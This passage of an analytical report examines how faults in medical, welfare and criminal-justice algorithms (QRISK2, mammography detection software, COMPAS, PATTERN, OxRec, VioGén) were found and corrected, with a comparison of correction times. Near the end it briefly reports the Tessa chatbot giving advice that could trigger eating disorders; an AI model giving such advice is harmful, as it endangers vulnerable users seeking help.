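The dates come mostly from Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016), Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* and MHRA (2016). They show that the first warning took more than six years, and the repair then took about six weeks from the day the regulator heard of the fault. The record is less impressive given what GP leaders told Pulse, a magazine for GPs: pop-up messages had appeared for some months while the calculator kept running. The MHRA said it would look into why the calculator had stayed on for so long.

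TPP reported the fault before the press knew about it, so the case counts as a quiet correction by the usual test. But publicity may have hastened the calculator's shutdown, since TPP disabled it in the same week that Pulse first reported the errors.

Pulse first reported hundreds of thousands of wrong scores, while the MHRA referred to a "limited number" of patients. NHS England later told Pulse that as many as 260,000 patients might need a review, and TPP gave Digital Health a range of 260,000 to 270,000. Both multiplied about 100 patients per practice by about 2,600 practices. The figures estimate how many patients' records had to be checked, and most of those patients needed no change of treatment. TPP, which had an interest in a low number, expected only a handful to have crossed a treatment threshold, but GP leaders expected considerably more work.

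NHS England told doctors to start with patients who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to above it. Patients who might have been taking statins unnecessarily were harder to identify. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so a new score of 9% could mean that the patient had never needed the drug or that it was working. Geddes passed on advice that doctors should admit this uncertainty and could offer a trial period without the drug. OxRec caused a similar problem because nobody could reconstruct what a judge would have done with the right score, but GPs could at least recall the patient and decide again.

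TPP had little reason to resist correction. It gained nothing from wrong scores, doctors could use the website in the meantime, and the regulator could order the calculator switched off. Britain's tax authority was in a similar position when it restored a check it already had.

### Computer-aided mammography

A weak tool can stay in use for decades when nobody loses by keeping it. In June 1998 the Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, the X-rays doctors use to screen for breast cancer. A radiologist examined the images, then checked the spots the software had marked as suspicious and decided whether to call the woman back. Congress told Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to pay extra for computer-aided detection, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

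The approval rested largely on old mammograms in which radiologists had overlooked a cancer. The software marked many of those cancers, which showed that it could find tumours, but not what radiologists would do with its marks in daily work. Screening finds cancer in roughly five of every 1,000 women. If the software puts two false marks on each normal examination, a radiologist who screens 1,000 women has to dismiss about 2,000 false marks to benefit from the few that point to a cancer, most of which she would have seen anyway.

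*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 US clinics, seven of which introduced detection software between 1998 and 2002. Biopsies rose by about 20% in those seven, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. The radiologists' inexperience with the software may explain this result. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) reported a British trial in which one reader with the software detected about as many cancers as two readers without it, though the single reader recalled slightly more women. The software could therefore save labour in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. Most US clinics already used one reader, so the software had to improve accuracy to be worth paying for there.

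By 2015, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. That year, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83% of cancers with the software and 90% without it. The women were not randomly assigned, so this difference may partly reflect different patients, but perhaps radiologists relaxed when the software left a suspicious area unmarked.

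*Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States, 2008 to 2016* (Keen et al., 2018) found that 92% of US digital mammography facilities still had computer-aided detection software in 2016. In 2017, new billing codes folded the separate payment for it into the price of a mammogram. Newer software then gradually replaced it, so the correction has no single date.

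Clinics earned a little each time they used the software, and a radiologist who dropped it might have worried about being sued over a missed cancer. Patients were unlikely to complain, because a woman whose unnecessary biopsy found no cancer was more likely to feel relieved than to suspect the software. This case is the best argument here for the looser version of the tragedy thesis, which holds that quiet corrections happen but are rare. However, the harm per patient was small, and a tool that adds nothing is a less serious failure than one that ruins families.

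Researchers are testing the newer AI readers much more thoroughly. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Digital Health, reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced the reading work by 44%.

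Some tumours found by screening would never have caused trouble, so a better test than the number of detections is how many women develop cancer between screenings after an all-clear. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in The Lancet, reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that AI was substantially worse. German researchers followed about 460,000 women in routine screening and also detected more cancers with AI, although the radiologists chose when to use it (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025, Nature Medicine). In February 2025 the British government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women.

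MASAI covered one Swedish programme and one product, so clinics elsewhere can't be sure of the same result. But the researchers tested what happens when radiologists work with the software. In the 1990s, such testing came only after approval and payment.

### England's breast screening announcement

On 2 May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a "computer algorithm failure" dating back to 2009 had left an estimated 450,000 women in England without their final invitation to breast screening. He said that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. These numbers came from statistical modelling, not from a list of patients. Newspapers reported a deadly computer error, and thousands of worried women and relatives called a helpline.

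Within months officials had cut the estimated number of women affected to well under half the first figure, and the estimated number of lives possibly shortened to no more than about 75. In December 2018 an independent review commissioned by the government concluded that the computer system had not failed in the way Hunt described. The people running the programme had never agreed on the age at which screening should stop.

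Screening units invite women from each general practice every three years. A woman's practice might come up when she is 67 years and 10 months old, and again when she is 70 years and 10 months. If the computer stops after the first invitation, it is right to do so if the programme ends at a woman's seventieth birthday, but she has missed a screening if it ends at her seventy-first. A 2013 service specification used the later limit, but local units and their software did not consistently follow it. Whether a woman had "missed" a screening therefore depended on which document you read, and the first estimate applied the later limit to years in which the programme had not clearly adopted it.

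The medical harm was uncertain too. Hunt acknowledged that experts disagreed about the benefit of screening at that age, and a large English trial was testing whether it helps women in their early seventies. A group of doctors wrote to The Times advising women who felt well to ignore the offer of a catch-up appointment.

The episode had nearly everything that makes a public tragedy, including estimated deaths, front-page coverage and an angry Parliament. The government responded with fast redress, promising letters within weeks and appointments within six months. But on Hunt's own account officials had known of the problem since January, and the missed invitations had ended around the start of the year, so public alarm was not what stopped them. The alarm also drew attention to the wrong fault. The software was doing roughly what its designers intended, and the programme needed one written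 age limit and a check that everyone was using it.

### Why medical faults rarely become tragedies

Medical researchers can count the cases a model missed more easily than auditors of welfare systems can. A hospital usually learns within days who developed sepsis, whether or not the model flagged them, while a benefits agency learns about fraud mainly among the people it investigates. The Michigan researchers also worked for the university whose hospital used the model and were free to publish, whereas Sandra Palmen's memo about the Dutch benefits scandal stayed inside the tax authority for more than three years.

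Doctors also owe a duty to each patient, which helps with redress. NHS England told GPs to inform everyone whose QRISK2 score had been wrong by a clinically important amount and to explain what it meant for their care. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, kept collecting money from people after it had turned off the automatic decisions that accused them. Medical regulators can also be powerful, though not consistently. The MHRA had a calculator disabled, while its US counterpart approved the mammography software on thin evidence and left oversight of Epic's model to hospitals. Hospitals and manufacturers also report incidents and faulty devices, which can alert a regulator before researchers have enough data for a study.

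Medical harm is much harder to see than the harm from Robodebt, whose victims received letters demanding money they did not owe. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and statins would cut that risk by a quarter. If a coding error hides their risk and none of them takes statins, about 1,200 will have a heart attack or stroke, compared with 900 if they had all taken the drug. The error would cause about 300 heart attacks and strokes, which is more serious harm than many scandals involve. But no one could tell which 300 of the 1,200 patients statins would have protected, and each patient's doctor could explain the illness by age, smoking or bad luck.

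Newspapers will usually not find the patient who died of sepsis after the software gave no alert, or the Black patient who never heard that a programme passed her over, so waiting for a tragedy would be an especially poor way to discover faults in medical screening tools. Finding those faults requires comparing the tools' scores with the outcomes of large numbers of patients, which many hospitals don't do. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that US health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. In their study, the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that borrowed its threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

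## Reoffending scores: publicity, scheduled checks and inspection

A reoffending score is harder to check than a sepsis alert because the outcome takes years to appear, and never appears for people who stay locked up. The faults in four well-known tools were exposed in different ways. Journalists analysed COMPAS in Florida, a law required yearly checks of the US federal prison tool PATTERN, inspectors examined OxRec in the Netherlands, and killings drew attention to Spain's VioGén. The owners of PATTERN and OxRec fixed the definite coding errors that checkers found, while COMPAS, the most widely criticised of the four, stayed in use largely unchanged.

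### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using criminal records and a questionnaire. Northpointe, a company now called Equivant, sold it to courts and prisons across the United States and kept the formula secret. In May 2016 the news site ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues, which made COMPAS the standard example of a biased algorithm.

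The journalists had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They looked up who faced a new criminal charge within two years and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among people with no new charge, 45% of Black defendants had scored 5 or more, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new charge, 28% of Black defendants had scored below 5, compared with 48% of white defendants.

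That July, Northpointe replied that the scores meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, about 63% of the Black defendants and about 59% of the white defendants reoffended. Both sides used the same data, and both calculations were sound.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| People flagged as high risk | 50 | 25 |
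| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged people who do not | 20 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |

The flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches 60% of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in Group A who would never reoffend is three times as likely to get a flag. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the link as

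false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flags that are right, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. If v and c are the same for two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless every flag is right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in general. A developer could cut Group A's false flags from 20 to 7 while still catching 30 reoffenders, but then 81% of Group A's flags would be right, and a flag would mean something different in each group.

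The two measures suit different questions. A judge needs a score of 8 to mean the same for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being flagged anyway. Both sides counted new charges rather than new crimes, so neither measure shows how much crime each group commits. If police are more likely to catch a Black offender than a white one for the same offence, a score can predict charges equally well for both groups and still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit.

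ProPublica published its data, so other researchers could check the analysis. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake hardly changed the false positive rates, but it had gone unnoticed for three years in one of the field's most reused datasets.

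A less disputed criticism of COMPAS, which got less attention, concerned its accuracy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the Broward data, and that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well. So did groups of people recruited online who read a short description of each defendant. These results cast doubt on whether a secret commercial product was worth buying, whether or not its scores were fair.

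The main legal challenge changed little. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his high COMPAS scores, and Loomis argued that he could not contest a secret formula. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not let them decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also ordered written warnings that, among other things, the formula is secret and studies had raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Corrections agencies in Wisconsin and New York were still using COMPAS in the mid-2020s.

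COMPAS is therefore good evidence that wide publicity does not guarantee a correction. It is weaker evidence that owners ignore faults, because its owners could cite a respectable measure by which it was fair, and no change could have satisfied both sides. The dispute may have influenced later tools more than it influenced COMPAS.

### PATTERN's yearly check

The First Step Act of 2018 lets people in US federal prisons earn earlier release by working or taking courses, but only if a tool called PATTERN puts them in the minimum or low risk category. The act requires the attorney general to review and validate the tool every year, to look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups, and to publish the results.

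Prisons began using version 1.2 in January 2020. That August the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, who had found several errors by the autumn. The *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes them. Some were in the table of points. On the scale for violent reoffending by women, the longest criminal record should have added 10 points, but the table gave 20. A woman whose other answers came to 5 points should have scored 15, which is low risk, but the wrong table gave her 25, which is medium. Because the higher of a prisoner's two ratings counts, that error alone could have kept her from early release.

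Other errors had distorted the data the developers used to calculate the points. They had counted each day of work in the prison factories as a separate completed programme, and people who joined a course as having finished it. They had also used people's age at release, although prisons score them on their age at assessment. When the consultants recalculated with corrected data, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

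They then compared the old and corrected versions for everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Everyone compared | 130,669 |
| In a different category under the corrected version | 14,170 |
| Moved from medium down to low | 2,893 |
| Moved from low up to medium or high | 2,585 |

Press reports cited a figure of about 14,000 people, but most of them moved between minimum and low risk or between medium and high, which did not affect their eligibility. Judged by the corrected version, the errors wrongly excluded about 2,900 people and wrongly admitted almost as many.

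The National Institute of Justice argued that nobody had lost credits, because the pandemic had stopped prisoners from taking courses. But prisons were also using the score as one factor in deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, so someone with a wrong score might have stayed in a crowded prison during an outbreak.

The review, first released on 20 January 2021, committed prisons to reassessing all 14,170 people. Almost at once, a revised text reduced this to 1,745 people by the end of February. These were the people whose category changed when prisons corrected errors in the published tables. The stated reason for the reduction was that the attorney general had not yet approved the new version of the scoring tool, which everyone else had to wait for.

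In December 2021 the next review set out version 1.3. According to the National Institute of Justice, this version predicted reoffending well across racial groups, but some scales still overestimated general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Others underestimated violent reoffending by Black people and Native American men. National Public Radio (NPR) investigated the following month. *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners*, NPR's story as republished by the local station WUNC, reports that about 14,000 people were still waiting for a new assessment. It also quotes a civil liberties lawyer who said the tool put only 7% of Black people in the minimum-risk category, compared with 21% of white people.

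The department planned to introduce the new version in early May 2022, about a year and a half after the consultants found the errors. Reporters could not have caused the discovery or the rebuilding of the tool, since both came before NPR's investigation. Outside pressure probably mattered more for a change separate from the coding repairs, in which the department moved the boundaries between risk levels on the general scale. The department estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might qualify as minimum or low risk as a result, according to Connecticut Public's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released*. The story credits pressure from scholars and campaigners, but a department spokeswoman had already named the boundary change as an option in January.

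The yearly check found faults within a year that might otherwise have lasted as long as OxRec's did, and nobody had to suffer visibly first. It was much less effective at getting the repair to prisoners quickly. The law set a date for the review, but the reassessments needed a political appointee's approval.

### OxRec's swapped formulas

Because OxRec's formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped, prisoners' scores were too low and non-prisoners' scores were too high. The two groups need different formulas because they reoffend at different rates. Almost half of former Dutch prisoners are in trouble with the law again within two years, compared with about 34% of people given community service or probation supervision, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026).

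The Dutch software also contained a wrong number for drug misuse, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. As a result, the formula raised the rate of reoffending for drug misuse by 67% instead of 77%. Leaving aside a later Dutch adjustment, a drug user whose two-year risk should have been 51% would have come out at about 49%. Because OxRec calls a general risk above 50% high, this small error would have changed the label from high to medium.

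To measure the combined effect, the inspectors simulated all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. For general reoffending, 14.4% of the combinations landed in too low a category and 6.7% in too high a one. For violent reoffending, where the two formulas differ less, about 6% landed in the wrong category. These percentages include both the effect of the coding errors and the effect of omitting two characteristics from the Dutch version, a migration background and severe mental illness.

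The much-quoted 21% comes from a simulation that gave rare combinations of answers the same weight as common ones, so it is not the share of real people whom OxRec misjudged. Three of the four detention lengths in the tool are six months or more, so long-term prisoners probably make up far more of the simulation than of the real caseload. Since the swap lowered prisoners' scores, the simulation may exaggerate how often OxRec underestimated risk in practice. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) puts the error at about a quarter of recommendations and says officers used the tool about 44,000 times a year, which would suggest some 10,000 wrong categories a year if the simulation matched the real caseload.

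#### A test that needs no reoffenders

The probation service could have found the coding errors in an afternoon. The developers had published the formula, so a tester could have invented some people, worked out their scores in a spreadsheet and compared them with the software's output. The test would not have required data on real offenders or a two-year wait. The inspectors found that the calculated risk of reoffending was never exactly right, although some differences were too small to show after rounding.

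Even a crude version of the test would probably have found errors. If 21% of combinations end up in the wrong category, a random sample of ten has about a 91% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of twenty about 99%. A tester might have accepted the missing characteristics, which account for part of the 21%, as intended. But comparing percentages rather than categories would have made the test far more sensitive.

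Before the service adopted OxRec, the developers tested the formula on 15,401 Dutch people and lowered its estimates because it greatly overstated their reoffending. But the software the service then ran did not match the tested formula. With PATTERN's point tables and Britain's QRISK2 heart calculator, errors also arose between a correct analysis and the software people used. A certificate of validation gives little assurance unless someone also checks the installed software, and checks it again after each change.

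#### Inspection, repair and pause

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid began its investigation in January 2025 and warned the service's managers that July. According to *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the ministry heard at about the same time and received the final report in December. The service repaired the swap, which had lasted seven years, within a few months of the warning.

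The pause took longer and looks less independent of publicity. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note dated 5 February, warned the state secretary that the findings would probably attract political attention. The report was due out on 12 February, and the service paused OxRec that same day. The service may have needed that long to prepare, as the government told parliament. But an owner that knows its fault will be made public within a week also has a strong reason to be able to say by then that the tool is off.

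The service had told the inspectors that a shutdown would seriously harm its operations, but it later replaced the score with measures such as having a second colleague review the advice. Replacing the score was evidently possible, though it is unknown whether the new measures work as well.

The government wants OxRec back in use. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid argues that the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent and can protect officers from errors of reasoning. The service has promised to verify all the software before it resumes using the tool, and to investigate whether the tool discriminates. The state secretary promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

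There is a reasonable case for resuming, since unaided officers also make mistakes and theirs are harder to inspect. But correcting the code would not fix the tool's other weaknesses. Its weights are based on data from Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009, and the Dutch service defines 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. Its AUROC, the accuracy measure used for the sepsis models, was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in the Netherlands. It also assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness, which lowers the scores of people who do. The service could address most of this by recalculating the weights from its own records since 2018.

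The argument over discrimination is harder to settle. OxRec uses a person's income and neighbourhood, either of which can stand in for ethnicity. The law professor Gijs van Dijck raised concerns about the neighbourhood score in 2020. The service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, the score does little harm, but there is also little reason to keep it. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary agreed that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic and said the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions. Nobody had tested how much accuracy OxRec would lose without these factors.

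### VioGén and the women it rated at low risk

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines the woman's protection, from occasional phone calls to constant guarding. Officers can raise the level but rarely do.

Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police near Madrid, and VioGén rated her risk as low. He killed her seven weeks later, in January 2022. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré, who covered her case in The New York Times in July 2024, reported that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after police assessed them with VioGén, and that officers accepted its rating about 95% of the time. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

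Even a useful tool could produce that last figure. Suppose police use a tool to assess 100,000 women, and it rates 80,000 of them as low risk. If 1 in 10,000 of the low-risk women dies, and the death rate among the other 20,000 is three times as high, there are 8 deaths in the low-risk group and 6 in the other. The tool has correctly identified the women in greater danger, but 57% of the deaths are among women it rated as low risk because there are four times as many of them.

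The example does not clear VioGén, because counting deaths can't settle whether a better questionnaire, or an officer with more time, would have revealed the danger to Hemid. Answering that also requires access to the cases that ended without a killing. The research organisation Eticas offered to audit the system, but the ministry did not give it access to the data. In 2022 Eticas published an external audit based on public documents, official statistics and interviews with about 30 women who had been through the process. Eticas criticised the lack of independent oversight and the police's heavy reliance on the automatic score, but it could not test the formula, so the ministry could keep treating its own evaluations as the better evidence.

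The ministry changed the tool several times. In 2019 it added a second scale to detect the risk of a killing, after researchers compared fatal cases with non-fatal ones. The original scale predicted further violence of any kind, which is much more common than killing and has partly different warning signs. In January 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2 and removed the lowest rating, "not appreciated", so every active case now counts as at least low risk. This gives more women some protection, but it does not help officers tell which women rated low risk are in the greatest danger.

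Of the four tools, VioGén is the closest to an example of tragedy leading to change. The deaths are public, the victims are named, and a minister came under pressure. Researchers used the deaths to redesign the questionnaire, but the killings continued through years of revisions. Switching the system off was not an obvious remedy, because police would then have had to ration protection by some other method. The New York Times also reported official figures showing that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007, though policing and the law changed in many other ways during those years.

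### What detention hides

Suppose a tool gives each of 200 defendants a 60% chance of reoffending, and a judge detains them all. If the true chance is 40%, 120 of them would not have reoffended, rather than the 80 implied by the scores. None of the 120 can prove it, because all 200 were detained and have the same record of no crimes outside jail. A hospital patient who gets an unnecessary sepsis alert at least has test results showing no sepsis.

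The opposite error is easy to see, because if a judge releases someone with a low score and that person kills, newspapers can name the victim, the killer and the tool. Public tragedies will therefore tend to push reoffending scores upwards, even if they are already too high. Parliament's question about violent offenders released early because of OxRec is an example of this pressure. The state secretary also told members that there was no known case of someone receiving a demonstrably heavier punishment because of the algorithm, but this is little reassurance because there is almost no way such a case could become known.

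Occasionally an outside event reveals the hidden errors. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Johnnie Baxstrom, whom New York had kept in a hospital for the criminally insane after his sentence ended. The state then moved 967 similarly detained patients to ordinary hospitals, although psychiatrists had considered them too dangerous to be held there. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years, and fewer than 3% went back to a secure hospital. Without the ruling, the psychiatrists could have gone on believing that their predictions were right.

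A score's effect is hard to isolate when an officer also makes a judgement. Dutch officers' conclusions matched OxRec's category 78% of the time in 2023 and 2024, according to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid. The score may have influenced the officers, or they may have reached the same result from the same criminal record. The software displayed the score just before it asked for the officer's own conclusion, and a training podcast compared officers' unaided judgement to tossing a coin. Some officers told the inspectors that OxRec could be the deciding factor in a doubtful case. Because an officer always signs the advice, the service can still say that the algorithm did not make the decision.

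Judges rarely admit what difference a score made, but *Machine Bias* describes one who did. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Paul Zilly to two years in prison after seeing his COMPAS scores. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without the scores. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez discovered that an officer had answered one question wrongly, but he could not show how much the answer mattered because the formula was secret.

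Successful protection also makes the ratings harder to evaluate. If police guard 100 women whom VioGén rates at high risk and nobody attacks them, the ratings look like false alarms, even if the protection prevented attacks. Retraining the tool on those results might cause it to underrate the risk to women in similar circumstances.

Researchers can partly get around this by comparing decision-makers. Imagine that a court assigns similar cases to two judges by rota, 1,000 to each. The stricter judge releases 700 people, of whom 140 reoffend. The more lenient judge releases 900, of whom 225 reoffend. The lenient judge therefore releases 200 more people and has 85 more reoffenders, which suggests that roughly 43% of those extra people reoffend. If the tool had given such people a 60% risk, it overestimated their risk.

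Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026) reports that the Dutch government's economic research bureau thinks econometric methods can reliably measure an algorithm's social effects if researchers evaluate the algorithm, the human decision and the resulting intervention together. The service can do this for OxRec by comparing its advice and later reoffending before and during the tool's pause. But researchers can't learn from the comparison of judges about defendants whom every judge would detain, and a wrong score is likely to harm those defendants most.

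## Correction times compared across many cases

Fifteen failures in welfare, medicine and criminal justice have dates firm enough to compare. Ranges appear where only the year or season is known. Where wide press coverage has no clear starting date, the first lawsuit or published finding counts as exposure. The table lists cases by how quickly a response followed a warning, fastest first, and its last three columns are in months.

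| System | Deployed | First documented warning | Exposure or formal finding | Correction | Deployment to warning | Warning to correction | Exposure to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK child benefit checks | Aug 2025 or later | Oct 2025 | Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 | Under 3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| OxRec's swapped formulas | 2018 | Jul 2025 | Feb 2026 | Autumn 2025 | 79–90 | 2–4 | Corrected before exposure |
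| QRISK2 in SystmOne | 2009 | Early 2016 or before | May 2016 | May 2016 | More than 72 | About 4 or more | Under 1 |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | 2017 | Apr 2021 | Apr 2021 | Late 2021 | 40–51 | 6–9 | 6–9 |
| MiDAS | Oct 2013 | 2014 | Apr 2015 | Aug 2015 | 3–14 | 8–19 | 4 |
| PATTERN 1.2 | Jan 2020 | Autumn 2020 | Jan 2021 | May 2022 (planned) | 8–10 | 18–20 | 16 |
| Dutch algorithm for preventing benefit debts | 2022 | May 2025 | May 2025 | None by Dec 2026 | 29–40 | 19 so far | 19 so far |
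| Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot | Mar 2023 | Mar 2022 | None known | Nov 2023 | Warned before launch | 20 | None known |
| Dutch childcare benefits rule | Unclear | Mar 2017 | Sep 2018 | Oct 2019 | Unknown | 31 | 13 |
| Epic's sepsis model | 2017 | Feb 2019 | Jun 2021 | Nov 2022 | 14–25 | 45 | 17 |
| South Africa's relief grant checks | Apr 2022 | Jun 2022 | Jun 2022 | None by Dec 2026 | 2 | 54 so far | 54 so far |
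| Robodebt | Apr 2015 | Nov 2014 | Dec 2016 | Nov 2019 | Warned before launch | 60 | 35 |
| SyRI | 2014 or later | 2014 | Mar 2018 | Feb 2020 | Warned before launch | 62–73 | 23 |
| Sweden's parental benefit profiling | By 2018 | 2018 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 | Unknown | 83–94 | 12 |
| US mammography software | 1998 | 2007 | 2007 | Gradual, after 2016 | About 108 | 108 or more | 108 or more |

COMPAS, VioGén, Optum's algorithm and England's breast screening programme are missing from this comparison because people disagreed about the fault or because the correction has no clear date.

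The public tragedies can't be identified from the delays alone. Ranked by delay, MiDAS, the Dutch childcare benefits rule and Robodebt are fifth, ninth and twelfth, about where three cases picked at random would fall.

In some cases most of the delay came before anyone documented the fault, and in others it came after critics had objected. The coding errors in QRISK2 and OxRec lasted more than six years before anyone documented them, and then the owners acted within months. Critics objected to Robodebt, SyRI and Smart Check before they started, and the owners took between 20 and 73 months to stop. A coding error is hard to see but easy to fix, whereas a harsh policy is easy to see but hard to stop, because somebody important has usually promised savings from it. People can be exposed to a fault for a long time even when the owner responds quickly to a warning. OxRec's swapped formulas lasted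 more than 80 months in all, longer than Robodebt's 55 months of averaging.

Exposure may have sped up correction a little. In eight cases it came after the first warning and before the correction, and in six of those the wait was shorter after exposure than before it. In the other two, Robodebt and PATTERN, it was longer. But if exposure had no effect and came at a random moment during the wait, each case would have an even chance of showing a shorter wait after exposure, and six or more of the eight would do so about 14% of the time.

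These fifteen cases can't support a much stronger conclusion, because they are the ones that somebody documented well. The ranking also depends on which warning counts as the first. If OxRec's were the 2020 warning about discrimination, the delay until the 2026 pause would be five or six years, and OxRec would fall from second place to near the bottom. That warning doesn't belong in the row on the swapped formulas, but a researcher working from headlines could easily confuse the two problems.

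### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Of the 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues traced, 24 ended with the algorithm being abandoned. This 60% doesn't measure how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers picked cases that covered many fields and had good public records, and stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new themes. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one customer gave it up. For example, they counted the crime forecasting software PredPol, although records requests showed that it still had contracts with dozens of US cities after some had dropped it.

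They divide a campaign into six phases. Someone discovers the algorithm or its harm. Critics then gather evidence (diagnosis), spread the word (dissemination), and argue with the owner (dialogue). The owner or a public authority then makes a decision. The last phase, "death", covers what happens after the algorithm is abandoned, including any redress. Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones.

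Correction times vary widely. The US National Eating Disorders Association released its chatbot Tessa in February 2022. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. An executive accused her of lying, but two days after the post the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. Pittsburgh began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017, and residents learned of it 20 months later from a research paper. The city did not say that the pilot had ended until June 2020, after students had organised a petition. Jordan has used an algorithm called Takaful since 2019 to decide which poor families get cash assistance. Officials changed it after complaints, but in 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that it was wrongly excluding people in need. It was still running when Johnson and colleagues finished their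 study.

Johnson and colleagues tie these differences to seven factors. Three concern what the public can see: whether the owner announced the algorithm in advance, whether outsiders can test it, and how much attention the criticism gets. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Algorithms that other processes depended on were harder to drop. When courts ruled against formulas that set people's hours of home care, for instance, officials scrambled to create a new way to allocate it. The other two factors are the owner's purpose in using the algorithm and the law.

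Advance notice produced the least harmful outcome. Missouri published its plan for a home care formula before using it. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses then worked out how it would affect 1,200 patients and found that many would face severe cuts. The state dropped the formula before it hurt anyone.

Most owners that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. When a court or government agency forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement over an algorithm that set care budgets.

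Publicity could bring change far faster. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool that scored reports of child maltreatment. By Johnson and colleagues' count, it decided to stop two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. A US senator had contacted the department in the meantime. But the tool was a pilot, which the department could end by itself. Amsterdam's Smart Check, also a pilot, ended without a comparable story.

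Johnson and colleagues write that highly visible cases were "significantly more likely" to get a timely response, that complaints settled in private were "significantly less likely" to end in abandonment, and that forced abandonments took a "significantly longer time". "Significantly" here means only "much", since they report no statistical test for any of these statements. They used thematic analysis, in which researchers read the sources, label events and look for recurring patterns.

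A test would also have to separate factors that tend to occur together. Tessa was a stand-alone consumer product, its users could see the harmful advice themselves, and screenshots of it spread widely. Any of these factors could explain why Tessa disappeared within two days, and a welfare model usually has none of them.

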